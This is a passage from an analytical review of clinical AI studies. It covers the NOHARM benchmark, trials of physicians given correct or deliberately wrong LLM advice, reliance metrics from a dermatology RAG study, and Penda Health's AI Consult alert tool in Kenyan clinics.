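| Urine test and return advice, but no antibiotic | 9/9 = 100% | 9/33 = 27% | 43% | Yes |

The third plan has by far the lowest score, even though everything in it is sound and a doctor checking it line by line would find nothing to correct. A single rater can also change the result considerably. If one of the three raters had given the antibiotic 8, its weight would fall to 8, the plan's F1 would rise to 69%, and the plan would no longer have a severe error.

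### Severe errors and the comparison with doing nothing

The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% for LiSA, a clinical search assistant, to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, a general model from 2025. The LiSA figure comes from *Independent benchmark* (2026), published by its maker, AMBOSS. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports the Llama figure, along with 8.9% for GPT-5.5, the lowest it gives for a general model.

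These are rates of potential harm, assuming someone follows the plan as written and does nothing more. No patient received the advice. In practice, a doctor might order the missing test anyway, and many patients who miss a test come to no harm. Wu and colleagues say the rates should not be read as rates of clinical events.

The NOHARM researchers picked cases that had puzzled a doctor and mattered clinically, so their results don't measure how often a chatbot goes badly wrong on a question about a cold. Klaus and MacCarthy therefore generalize too far when they say that GPT-5.5's healthcare-related answers could do severe harm almost one time in ten.

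More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and this share tended to be larger for weaker systems. Longer answers covered more of the necessary actions, so Wu and colleagues tested a penalty for length, which barely changed the ranking of the models.

*IatroBench* (2026), a separate benchmark that scores harm from omission from 0 to 4, suggests that this harm depends on the topic as well as the model. In one harm reduction scenario, GPT-5.2 scored 4, the worst possible score, while the five other models scored 2 or lower. On several emergency scenarios, GPT-5.2 scored 0. Many of these scores are rough because each comes from a single response, but a model with a low average could still leave out a great deal on a particular subject.

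Wu and colleagues also scored a plan of doing nothing, which carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system they tested. They argue that the risk of AI advice has to be compared with the risk of getting no advice, since many patients wait a long time for a specialist or never see one. That is reasonable, but doing nothing is a weak comparison here because each of these patients already had a doctor who was concerned enough to ask for help. The realistic alternative to the AI's plan was that doctor's own plan, or a wait for the specialist's reply.

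Benchmark scores are little help in choosing among the best models. In an earlier version of the paper, scores on a typical general or medical benchmark accounted for about half of the variation in severe-error rates across all models, but only 9% among the top half.

### Clinical tools and general models

The clinical RAG tools tested, including LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health, did better as a group than the leading general models. Their performance also dropped less when the researchers changed irrelevant details. General models gave their best answers only when told to be complete, while the clinical tools did about as well without such an instruction. This difference probably matters in practice, because a busy doctor is unlikely to type one.

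The differences among the clinical tools were not statistically significant, but two companies claim first place. AMBOSS ranks LiSA first, and Doximity says its own product came first for safety. In *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, Phull (2026), the company's chief medical officer, adds that Doximity Ask beat two newer general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

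A company could also have tuned its product to the test, because the researchers published 30% of the cases in June 2026. To learn how such tuning would affect scores, they built two systems with access to the published cases and their answers. Both scored almost perfectly on those cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the evaluated systems showed that pattern. Several of the researchers have consulted for Google or Google DeepMind, and one for Meta, but those ties would give them a reason to favour general models.

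Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, which compared the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with general models. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that the version Nature Medicine published in June 2026 used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models scored higher on MedQA and on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions.

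In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that the original manuscript's design had "fundamental flaws". Reviewers also worried that the general models had been trained on the benchmark questions. In response, the researchers added 100 real questions from physicians. Three physicians judged each answer without knowing which system had written it, and the general models again performed best.

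OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, saying the team had once asked for access to the company's system in order to build a competing product and had not disclosed this. The researchers stand by the study and their disclosures. Spichak also describes a later preprint in which OpenEvidence came out ahead, but the company had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

The two rankings conflict less than they appear to, because Vishwanath and colleagues did not test LiSA and their physicians judged answers partly on clarity, which helps fluent general models. NOHARM checks each plan against a list of specific actions, regardless of style. Its measure is more relevant to a hospital worried about safety, but it is too early to conclude that clinical tools are safer in general.

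NOHARM gives half credit for the right drug at the wrong dose, so its F1 score may understate dosing errors. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes medication errors by OpenEvidence, including a dangerously high dose.

### Physicians with and without GPT-5.4

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study to see whether AI helps doctors with the same cases. The 101 participants were fully trained US physicians, nearly all in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

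- Conventional resources: internet searches and medical reference works, with no AI tools.
- AI-assisted: a chat window to GPT-5.4, the strongest model in their tests at the time, April 2026.
- Any resource: whatever the physician liked, including other chatbots and commercial clinical tools.

The study used a crossover design, so every physician worked under every condition and served as their own comparison. The order of conditions varied between physicians, but what a physician learned from the AI on one case could still have influenced a later case done without it. The same AI grader scored all 606 plans using the same rubrics.

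Plans scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the conventional condition. But the gain was modest compared with the gap between unaided physicians and the leading models, and physicians who used AI still scored below those models working alone.

Some physicians never opened the chat window, which explains part of the shortfall. Plans written with AI were better than plans written without it, by a wider margin than in the randomised comparison, but physicians chose whether to use it, and those who did may have been better doctors or had easier cases. They sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better.

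The rest of the shortfall comes from what physicians did with the answers. Wu and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's advice with the final plan in 222 cases where a physician had consulted it. Physicians often left out important actions that the model had recommended, but they also thought of some that it had missed. When the researchers combined the physicians' plans with all of GPT-5.4's recommendations, the combined plans scored higher than GPT-5.4's answers alone.

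This is the reverse of automation bias. Appropriate reliance also means rejecting bad advice. Researchers have tested this separately by giving doctors deliberately wrong AI output. A hospital that urges its doctors to accept more of the AI's suggestions will probably see them accept more of the wrong ones too.

### Two earlier trials with GPT-4

Some of the same researchers had run two trials with GPT-4, a much weaker model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 plus their usual resources or those resources alone. In late 2023 the physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, naming possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4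 alone had a median score of 92%.

Every physician in the GPT-4 group whose transcript survived had used GPT-4, so failure to use it cannot explain that result. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may partly explain it. They had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while most of the physicians used chatbots less than once a week. The estimate of GPT-4's lead over the unaided group was also imprecise, at 16 points after adjustment with a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

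The second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), examined decisions about treatment and further tests. Ninety-two physicians worked through five cases in which new information arrived in stages. Those who used GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those who didn't, and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it. Brodeur and colleagues later compared o1-preview's scores with the GPT-4 and physician scores from this trial.

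Longer answers scored higher in that trial, and adjusting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. The scoring also did not penalize wrong answers. In a separate check, graders saw a risk of severe harm in 7.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it, so the higher scores did not come with a visible reduction in the risk of harm.

NOHARM's scoring fixes that weakness by counting harmful recommendations against the plan. In all three studies, though, the physicians were writing plans for a grader, not treating patients. The evidence is also mixed on whether doctors using AI do worse than the AI alone, since the treatment trial found no such gap. Where the gap appears, it may partly reflect how graders score what doctors write.

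### How far to trust the grading

The most serious objection to NOHARM is that it counts an action as missing unless the plan states it. Wu and colleagues concede that it may count implied actions as omissions. For example, a doctor who writes "treat as uncomplicated urinary infection" may intend to tell the patient when to come back, but NOHARM could count that advice as missing.

This probably hurts physicians more than models, because models tend to spell everything out. Physicians made relatively more errors in counselling (advising patients) and fewer in diagnosis, and counselling is also what a physician is most likely to do in person without writing it down. The researchers gave physicians almost the same instructions as the models, including the request to be complete. They also found that leaving out any one type of action, counselling included, did not change the models' ranking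 much, which supports the ranking more than the size of the gap between models and physicians.

The grader is an LLM that picks out the actions in a plan and matches them to the list, and another LLM then reviews the result. The researchers checked the grader against three physicians on 1,410 judgements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the grader's agreement with the physicians was 0.80, and the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.78. The figure was nearly the same when the researchers used an Anthropic model as the reviewer, which makes it less likely that a Google grader was favouring Google's models. Wu and colleagues still call the attribution of severe harm "inherently noisy". A single mismatch on a critical action can change the verdict on a whole case.

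The ratings come largely from specialists at academic medical centres, who may order more tests than a rural family doctor would. Where possible, the researchers assigned specialists from different institutions to the same case, and reviewers made minor changes in 61% of cases, partly to remove practices specific to one hospital. The researchers also told raters to ignore cost, so a plan full of marginal tests may score only slightly lower on NOHARM even though it would be expensive and tiresome for the patient.

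The cases are also short pieces of text. A specialist answering the original question could open the patient's chart, but the AI could not open it or ask questions. The researchers added some missing details to compensate, which they say may have helped both the models and the physicians. All the cases come from outpatient care and most were not urgent, so the rates may not hold on a hospital ward or in a routine appointment.

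These limits matter less for comparing one version of a system with the next, since both are tested on the same cases and scored by the same grader. ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the public site where developers submit systems for testing, puts the cost of a full run at roughly $125 to $400 for a large model, so a hospital or supplier could afford to repeat the test after every update.

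### Review by a second model

If most severe errors are omissions, a reviewer might add what the first plan left out. Wu and colleagues tested this with high-scoring models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in three arrangements: a model revised its own plan, a second model revised the first one's plan, or one model merged plans that several others had written independently. The reviewing model always received the full case and everything the earlier models had written.

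Plans reviewed by a different model scored an average of 2.6 F1 points higher than plans reviewed by the model that wrote them. The choice of the last model mattered more. Plans finished by the strongest model had a higher F1 score and a lower severe-error rate than plans from the best model working alone. Finishing with a weaker model brought no significant gain, and the researchers warn that a careless combination can make the advice worse. No doctor checked the revisions, so a weak reviewer may delete a good recommendation or add a bad one without anyone noticing.

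A hospital should therefore put its best model last and test the whole chain, rather than assume that two models are safer than one. The main experiments used general models, so they do not show how much adding a second model would improve the clinical tools, which made fewer severe errors when used alone.

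## Trials in which doctors were given wrong AI advice

In the NOHARM study, physicians with access to GPT-5.4 often lost points by leaving out its good advice. It is harder to study how doctors handle bad advice, because a strong model gives too little of it. Some researchers therefore plant errors in the advice, and others use a weaker model and record what doctors do when it is wrong. In both kinds of study, doctors followed wrong advice fairly often, even after a course on how to check it.

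### Errors planted in GPT-4o's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in NEJM AI in April 2026, reports the best-known trial of this kind. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and other researchers ran it with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

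In a trial between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could choose to consult a recommendation from GPT-4o, along with their usual reference sources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got GPT-4o's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

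Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The table shows the results, with confidence intervals from the preprint.

| Measure | Sound advice | Advice with errors | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
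| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These are averages over all six cases, and only three had errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the loss was about 28 points on each case with errors. The averages also include physicians who never saw the errors, since only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

However, automation bias probably doesn't explain all of that loss. A physician who rejects a wrong recommendation and works out the case alone has not been misled, but she will probably score lower than a colleague in the other group who had correct advice on the same case. The 14-point loss therefore includes both the harm of being misled and the lack of useful help. A third group with no AI advice would have separated the two effects.

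Doctors given wrong AI advice could lose a lot of help. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial by the same group, found that physicians with an LLM averaged 71.4% and those with only conventional resources 42.6%. The two trials may have used different cases, so one result can't simply be subtracted from the other.

### What the trial can't say about training

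The trial shows that these physicians could still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. It does not show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or many more. Sánchez (2026) notes this limitation in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, and classes the result as a preliminary signal. Ashoo (2026) writes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that AI literacy training made no difference in the trial, but the trial cannot show that without an untrained group.

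To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give some of each group sound advice and the rest flawed advice. If training works, the gap in performance between physicians given sound advice and those given flawed advice should be smaller among those who took the course.

The earlier trial has the same gap in its design because all 58 of its physicians had AI training. The 29-point difference between its groups therefore reflects access to an LLM, not the training, although the abstract calls for more AI education. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, mostly inexperienced chatbot users gained almost nothing from GPT-4. Inexperience could explain the smaller gain, but so could their far higher scores without GPT-4, which left much less room to improve, or other differences in the doctors and possibly the cases.

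*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* tested family doctors and internists before and after a course. They scored higher when using AI after the course. Participation was voluntary and the analysis covered only people who finished both tests, so the sample probably overrepresented doctors already keen on AI. The higher overall score also doesn't show that participants became better at rejecting wrong advice.

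### A traffic light beside the advice

The Lahore researchers then tried changing what physicians see on the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups got advice that contained errors in three of the cases. One group saw the advice alone and the other saw it with a nudge, a design feature meant to steer people's behaviour without restricting their choices.

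The nudge had two parts. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. Each recommendation also had a numerical rating and a coloured light next to it. According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the rating was the average confidence of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) in the recommendation. The light was red if that average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

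Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This doesn't show whether they rejected more wrong advice without also rejecting more correct advice, because the gain is an average over all six cases. The average would be about the same if scores rose 15 points on the three cases with wrong advice and didn't change on the others, or if they rose 20 points on those three and fell 5 on the others. In a clinic, where most advice is correct, the second pattern could leave patients worse off.

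Besides reminding physicians to be careful, the traffic light gave them a second opinion from three models on the case in front of them, and some of the benefit may have come from that information. The trial had no group that saw only the accuracy figure, so its results don't show which part worked.

The researchers had also inserted the errors deliberately, so a rating model only had to detect something that didn't fit. Models may be worse at detecting mistakes that they would have made themselves. If all three have the same wrong information about a drug, the display will show a green light beside the wrong advice, which might be worse than showing no light. A hospital considering such a display should test it on errors that its own system makes.

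### Two rates for appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A single score for how often people agree with the AI cannot distinguish good reliance from bad, because a doctor who agrees every time may have stopped thinking.

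In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations on average but still accepted half of them, so asking people how much they trust advice isn't enough to show whether they will follow it. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who mostly relied on their own judgement rather than the AI. The tendency to accept wrong advice therefore varies a good deal between groups and tasks.

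A more informative approach is to record the doctor's own answer first, then show the AI's answer and record the final decision. Researchers can then calculate two rates:

RAIR = wrong answers changed to the AI's correct answer / all cases where the doctor was wrong and the AI was right

RSR = correct answers kept / all cases where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. The ideal value of both is 1, according to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). A doctor who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who always ignores it has the reverse. Both rates leave out cases where the doctor and the AI were both right or both wrong at the start, because following the AI could not have improved or worsened those answers.

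In both Lahore trials with planted errors, physicians could consult the AI's recommendation before giving an answer, so the trials could not measure reliance in this way.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used both rates to study CORA, a RAG system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then has an LLM answer from the passages it finds. The LLM in this study was Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could run on its own machines. The wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, not ones planted by the researchers, and the invitation did not warn participants to expect any.

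The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, making 736 decisions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

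Physicians were wrong and CORA was right in 171 decisions, and they switched to the correct answer in 110 of them. They were right and CORA was wrong in 48, and they kept their answer in 31:

RAIR = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

RSR = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

So the physicians used some judgement, neither always deferring to CORA nor ignoring it. But they missed about a third of the chances to correct a mistake, and gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where CORA disagreed and was wrong.

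The picture changes when the same decisions are split by what the physician thought of the citations.

| Physician's view of the citations | Correct advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who had the correct answer kept it 92% of the time when no citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but only 34.8% of the time (8 of 23) when one did.

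A passage that CORA cites can mislead if it covers the right disease and drug but lacks the fact needed to answer the question. For the patient on warfarin, a guideline passage recommending trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for urinary infections would seem to support prescribing it, even though the passage doesn't mention blood thinners. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

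The figures for wrong advice are based on very few decisions. With a denominator of 23, a single decision changes the rate by more than four percentage points. The 95% interval is 17.2% to 52.6% for the lower rate and 79.2% to 100% for the higher one. The intervals are far apart, so a real difference is likely, but its size is uncertain.

It is also unclear whether the citations caused the change of mind, because the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who was already unsure might have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an experiment in which correct and incorrect answers appear with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages.

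It was reasonable for physicians to be swayed by supporting citations, though. In the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer in at least one citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Because answers that appear supported are usually right, the wrong ones are hard to catch.

### How accuracy can rise along with a dangerous error

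In the same study, physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with CORA. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse.

The two results fit together because physicians had many more chances to gain from CORA than to lose. The expected change in accuracy from following the advice is roughly:

change = a × RAIR − b × (1 − RSR)

In this study, a, the share of decisions in which the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, was 23.2% (171/736), and b, the share in which the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, was 6.5% (48/736). Good advice added 14.9 percentage points and bad advice took away 2.3, for a net gain of 12.6. The actual gain was 11.8 points because physicians also dropped a correct answer in six decisions where CORA agreed with them, which may have been slips or second thoughts.

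Average accuracy would have risen even if physicians had handled CORA's errors much worse. If they had given up their correct answer in all 48 decisions where they had one and CORA was wrong, accuracy would still have risen by about 7.6 points. They would have scored even higher by always accepting CORA's answer, which was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). Someone who looked only at average accuracy might therefore conclude that doctors should stop checking CORA's answers.

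There are good reasons not to draw that conclusion. Like an exam score, average accuracy ignores how serious each error is. Bad advice also harms patients whom the doctor would have treated correctly without the tool, and they are different people from those helped by good advice. An error presented with a guideline may be harder for the next doctor or pharmacist to question. Since many doctors may use the same system, one flaw can lead them all to the same mistake, whereas unaided doctors tend to make different ones.

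A better model could widen the difference between average accuracy and safety. As a model improves, it gives wrong advice in a smaller share of cases (b), so doctors' failures to resist that advice reduce average accuracy less and attract less attention. Doctors who have seen a tool be right hundreds of times may also check it less. For this reason, Chanda and colleagues want evaluations to report results separately for cases in which the doctor and the system disagree, especially those in which the system is wrong.

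*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a smaller study with a similar combination of results. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation. At least one was correct in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it.

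The assistant also ran in the background when doctors could not see it, so the researchers could count how often doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis by themselves. In consultations where the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors made the same error 38.8% of the time when they could not see the suggestion and 55.8% of the time when they could. Without this comparison, the researchers might have blamed the AI for all of those errors, although many of the cases were simply hard. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the harm is less certain than the benefit. One of the listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant. The doctors working without the assistant also could not use reference works, which probably made it look better.

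### Finding the errors at all

In a study published in npj Digital Medicine in September 2026, junior clinicians tried to identify hallucinations in medical information written by GPT-4o. The clinicians detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations, as Ashoo reports. Thirteen percent found none in any of their scenarios, and detection was no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

The clinicians were no better at finding errors in the dangerous cases. This matters for how hospitals plan professional review, because doctors may not check AI output more effectively when a mistake could kill someone. The encounters were simulated and the participants junior, so experienced specialists might do much better. The 84% of hallucinations that went unnoticed is also not a rate of harmful decisions, because doctors may not act on a hallucination they miss, and some false statements make no difference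 to treatment.

Experience seems to protect doctors only partly from wrong AI advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In another experiment, doctors did about as badly when the wrong advice supposedly came from a human expert as when it supposedly came from AI. Some of what people call automation bias may therefore be deference to a confident colleague.

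Doctors may also look less carefully when the AI raises no concern. Sánchez reports that ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

The evidence that explanations help people spot AI mistakes is poor, although they are often proposed for this purpose. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians cited in *From model failure to system harm*, a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect against this. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made the students'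 diagnoses less accurate, and correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

Clinical knowledge offers some protection against persuasive AI explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, who used a dermatology AI that gave plain-language explanations. A persuasive explanation made laypeople trust the AI more whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training.

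### From written cases to a clinic

In the Lahore trials, the AI advice had planted errors in half of the cases, and in the mammography experiment it was wrong in 12 of 40. Systems in clinical use are rarely wrong that often, so the average losses in these trials overstate the average loss in practice. If a wrong recommendation lowers performance on a case by about 28 points, as the first Lahore trial suggests, and a tool is wrong in one case out of 20, the average loss is about 1.4 points. The gain from the same tool on the other 19 cases would probably be larger.

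But frequent errors may also make participants more cautious. A physician who has just caught two bad recommendations will be suspicious of the third, while one who hasn't seen a mistake in months may not be. Doctors could therefore be more likely to accept any particular wrong answer in a clinic than in a trial, even though wrong answers are rarer there. Chanda and colleagues' study is closer to normal use in this respect, since CORA was wrong in about one decision in eight. But the study also made physicians judge every citation before deciding, which is more checking than a busy doctor would normally do.

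Written cases differ from practice in other ways. Participants may be careless because a wrong answer harms nobody, but they also don't have other patients waiting. They can't examine the patient, order a test or arrange a follow-up visit. In a clinic, blood results would show that some plans were wrong. The best check on these experiments is how clinicians respond to alerts in live care, as in the Kenyan primary care clinics that used a tool called AI Consult.

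The samples are too small to show which doctors are most at risk. The first Lahore trial had 22 physicians in each group, all from one country. Chanda and colleagues had more participants, but their finding about wrong advice comes from 48 decisions. Several studies using different tools and specialties found effects in the same direction, so the basic effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but estimates of its size are much less reliable.

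Most of the models are also out of date. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Llama-4 Scout was well behind the best models by the time Chanda and colleagues tested it. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so doctors using them should get bad advice less often, but they won't necessarily be better at recognising it. The errors that remain may well be the ones that look most plausible, whereas the researchers in the Lahore trials planted errors they expected a trained doctor to catch.

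## AI Consult in Kenyan primary care clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. AI Consult, an LLM tool built into the clinics' electronic record, checks clinicians' notes for mistakes during the visit. Researchers have reviewed the tool's advice and rated the notes that clinicians wrote with it. Unlike most studies of generative AI in medicine, this research also tracked how patients fared, by telephoning thousands of them.

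Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer. Clinical officers have three years of training and a one-year internship, and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

### What happens during a visit

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, required clinicians to click a button and choose one of four prompts. They did so in only about 60% of visits, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. Since January 2025 the tool has run automatically. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain that the software calls the model whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important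 field (main complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications) and moves on. The model reads everything entered so far and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

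The clinician can leave the decision unchanged in every case, even after a red alert.

One patient was a 17-month-old with watery diarrhoea but no fever or dehydration. A stool test found no parasites. The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis and prescribed rehydration salts and metronidazole, an antibiotic that also kills some parasites. AI Consult showed a red alert with the explanation that metronidazole is not indicated for uncomplicated gastroenteritis without evidence of such a parasite. The clinician removed the metronidazole and kept the rehydration salts.

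The alert was useful because it came before the mother left with the medicine. Penda had first considered running the check only when the patient moved on to the pharmacy or laboratory. In testing, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to change it.

Speed was also a main reason Penda chose GPT-4o. Reasoning models do better on difficult health questions but take longer to answer, and Penda decided that speed mattered more. GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini were not yet available. Even GPT-4o responded slowly when many clinicians used the tool at once, and Penda had to rework the code to bring the average response time below three seconds.

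### Setting the alert thresholds

Clinicians who see too many unnecessary warnings start to ignore all of them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Penda controlled this mainly through the prompt, which defines each alert colour and gives examples. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, because a clinician can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first. The missing details were reasonable to ask for, but recording them all would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

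Other problems appeared only once clinicians used the tool. Acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check of a half-written field, which produced another red alert, and so on. Some clinicians waited in case a warning was coming, so Penda added the green tick. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

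Better alerts were not enough to make clinicians act on them. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", in which the model's last response in at least one category was red. The tool also ran invisibly for clinicians without access, as a comparison. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others, and sent clinicians their own rates and their rank among peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who couldn't. Part of that fall could come from clinicians learning what to type to clear an alert, since the model receives only the text.

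Independent physicians later rated a sample of the visits. The table shows how often they found an error, according to the colour of the model's last response in that category.

| Last response | Diagnosis errors | Treatment errors |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours carry information, but a clinician who takes a green tick as proof that the treatment is right will be wrong about a third of the time, as judged by these physicians. For investigations, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. Stricter thresholds might catch more of these errors, but they would also interrupt clinicians more often.

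### The 2025 study by Penda Health and OpenAI

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. (The paper lists 20,589 visits with AI and 18,990 without, which total only 39,579. It probably swapped two digits in the AI figure, since OpenAI gives 20,859, which produces the reported total.) A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

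After the first month, which Penda treated as a settling-in period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). In absolute terms, the paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to about 50%. During the first month, when clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, treatment errors were only 4% lower, a difference that could have been due to chance.

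Penda also phones patients eight days after a visit. Among those it reached, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 60% of patients had no outcome data, so Korom and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

Patients' own reports are also an imperfect measure of care, because patients may prefer an inappropriate medicine. The toddler's mother, for example, might well have been happier with the metronidazole. Patients were less likely to go elsewhere for care if the physicians judged that they had received an inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than if all their medicines were judged appropriate (12.3%).

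OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who rated the notes. All but one of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. The raters weren't told which group each note came from, which limits how far these interests could have influenced the ratings but can't correct a problem with the notes themselves.

### Why better notes may not mean better care

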